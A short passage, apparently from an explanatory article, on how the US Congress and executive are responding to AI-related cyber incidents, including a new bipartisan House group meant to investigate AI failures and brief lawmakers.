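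Trump nevertheless replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, who had run cybersecurity at large companies. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Moira Bergin, a Democratic House staffer, said the incoming majority felt it had to fix the problem "whatever the cause". Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole, but by then a network of scientists had told them which chemicals to restrict.

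Congress may soon have a more regular source of advice on such incidents. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group that plans to investigate AI failures quickly and explain them to other lawmakers. Lau and colleagues report that the group will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, so some of those explanations may come from the companies whose systems failed.
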